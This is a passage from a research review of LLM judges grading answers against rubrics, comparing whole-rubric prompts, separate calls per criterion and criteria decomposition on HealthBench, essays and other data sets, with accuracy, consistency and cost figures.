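Consistency on ResearchQA improved a great deal for every judge. The gains on HealthBench were smaller, and Qwen3-32B didn't improve there. The HealthBench test set has only about 50 answers, so Qwen3-14B's rise from 34 to 38 percent is a difference of two answers.

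The researchers conclude that the training preserves the quality of judgments, but Qwen3-8B's agreement with GPT-4.1 fell by 4.2 points when Qwen3-8B was given the whole list and by 2.3 points when it was given each item alone. Consistency also doesn't prove quality, since a judge that always answered "not met" would show no interference, and Qwen2.5-7B nearly always gave that answer in the reversal test.

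Fine-tuning the judge on its own isolated analyses, joined into one long output, is simpler than self-distillation and did about as well on consistency. With Qwen3-14B on ResearchQA, it made 54 percent of answers fully consistent, compared with 52 percent for self-distillation. But it moved the judge's verdicts further from those of the original model than self-distillation did.

### Separate calls with newer judges

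Rao and Callison-Burch ran their three judges on nine data sets, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in the prompt. The data sets, all with human labels, include HealthBench, essays by English learners and several sets of chatbot replies.

Neither method was more accurate overall. Of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine data sets), the whole rubric did better in 13, separate calls did better in 11, and 3 were ties. The largest differences were on the learner essays, where showing the whole rubric raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to everyday questions, and Gemini's by 4.5 on HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies. Only the two essay gains clearly remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

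Luna's gain on the essays was uneven. Its accuracy rose from 13.2 to 30.6 percent on syntax and from 12.0 to 26.0 percent on vocabulary. On cohesion, the trait it scored most accurately with separate calls, its accuracy fell from 44.6 to 32.6 percent. This would fit a halo effect that pulled the scores for different traits closer together. Most of the scores from separate calls had been far too low, so a halo effect could have made them more accurate.

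On HealthBench, the choice of method changed each judge's accuracy by at most half a point. This doesn't contradict the finding of rubric interference, because the answers in this sample had only about two items each, so interference had little chance to occur.

Rao and Callison-Burch reran the whole-rubric calls on a tenth of the answers to see how many individual verdicts depended on the method. The table shows how often verdicts differed between the two methods and between two identical runs. The costs are for all nine data sets.

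| Judge | Verdicts that differ between methods | Verdicts that differ on a rerun | Cost, separate calls | Cost, whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23% | 14% | $1.84 | $1.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 7% | $20.59 | $11.52 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22% | 12% | $4.18 | $3.40 |

Switching methods changed between 3.5 and 10.3 more verdicts per 100 than rerunning the judge did. Interference probably explains some of the difference, but the two methods also use different prompts, and the runs with separate calls were eight days earlier. The changes mostly canceled out in the accuracy figures, so they would matter more for acting on individual verdicts than for comparing averages.

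Separate calls took almost five times as many requests (5,003 instead of 1,021) but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Under either method, the judge reasons about every criterion and explains its verdict, and that output accounts for most of the cost. Discounts on repeated instructions narrowed the gap further for Luna and DeepSeek. On HealthBench, separate calls doubled the number of requests and raised the cost by about a third for Luna and Gemini. An evaluator who suspects interference can therefore afford to check for it.

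### Breaking a rubric into smaller parts

Unlike making a separate call for each existing criterion, criteria decomposition rewrites a broad rubric as narrower criteria, scores each one and combines the scores. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compares it with four other methods. The simplest gives the judge the original rubric in a single call. Another, called list-of-items, makes a separate yes-or-no call for each item and adds up the results. In the third, a model rewrites the rubric in more detail, and in the fourth, a program searches for a better prompt.

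They tested the methods on four sets of expert-graded work: 235 student essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology, and the logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table shows the average distance from the experts' score as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better. The first figure in each cell is for the original rubric in a single call.

| Judge | Essays, decomposed | Harmful requests, decomposed | Biology, separate items | DNA orders, separate items |
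|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 → 13.6 | 9.8 → 23.5 | 12.0 → 14.4 | 3.8 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 → 15.5 | 10.5 → 19.6 | 13.1 → 14.6 | 4.5 → 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 → 14.2 | 11.4 → 21.8 | 15.2 → 13.6 | 4.1 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 → 16.7 | 14.6 → 25.1 | 17.5 → 14.8 | 10.5 → 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 → 18.0 | 13.3 → 38.7 | 26.3 → 15.5 | 6.0 → 8.1 |

Decomposition increased the error in all ten cases, though barely for GPT-4.1 on the essays. On harmful requests, all five judges were more than 20 points closer to the experts than the older judge Prometheus when they used the original rubric. With decomposition, four of the five were 11 to 17 points closer, so the improvement over Prometheus came from using better judges.

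Dev and colleagues suspect that decomposition overfitted, because a program chose the weight of each small criterion by testing on artificial examples, which may not resemble real answers. The rubrics may also be hard to express as a weighted sum. For example, an essay gets a 3 if it has one or more of several weaknesses. A response that refuses the harmful request gets a 0 whatever its other qualities, but a sum of partial scores can easily give it some credit.

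Grading each item separately helped only on the biology answers, and only for the three smaller models. Haiku improved most, from 26.3 to 15.5, but most of the other differences are within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. The biology answers are the closest match to HealthBench, since experts had already written 1 to 22 specific items for each question.

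Grading items separately produced smaller errors on questions with longer lists. This is partly arithmetic, because one wrong verdict shifts the total by 5 percent on a list of 20 items and by 50 percent on a list of two. Very few questions had long lists, so the trend is uncertain.

All five judges date from 2024 and 2025, and none was a reasoning model. Newer judges may have even less trouble grading several criteria at once, which would reduce the benefit of separate calls.

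### Detail as evidence for a single item

None of these four studies varied level of detail directly. The closest evidence comes from HelpSteer2, where one of the criteria is verbosity. Rao and Callison-Burch's rubric describes verbosity as the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asked for. They measured the judges' agreement with the human labels on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was between 0.58 and 0.69 on verbosity, but no higher than 0.33 on any of the other three criteria. On correctness, it was between 0.16 and 0.30.

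Judges can evidently recognize how detailed a reply is when asked, as Cao and colleagues also found. A judge that is unsure whether a reply is correct could therefore grade it on detail instead.

The low agreement on correctness doesn't show that judges make this substitution. The human labels for correctness correlate at 0.94 with those for overall helpfulness, so the annotators may themselves have been scoring their general impression of a reply. The rubric also defines a correct reply as one that includes all the pertinent facts, so some detail is relevant to correctness.

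If judges use detail as evidence of correctness, hiding the other criteria won't stop them, because they still see the detail in the answer. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 score one criterion at a time, it still lowered a summary's fluency score after they deleted a sentence. A narrow item such as "names a correct starting dose" should be less vulnerable to this than "fluency", since the judge can look for the dose. But an item such as "gives safe advice" is broad enough that the judge could grade it on a general impression.

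An experimenter could add three true sentences about diet to the blood-pressure answer and leave its advice about drugs unchanged. If the judge sees only the dose item and its verdict still changes more often than when it regrades the original answer, interference from other items can't be the cause.
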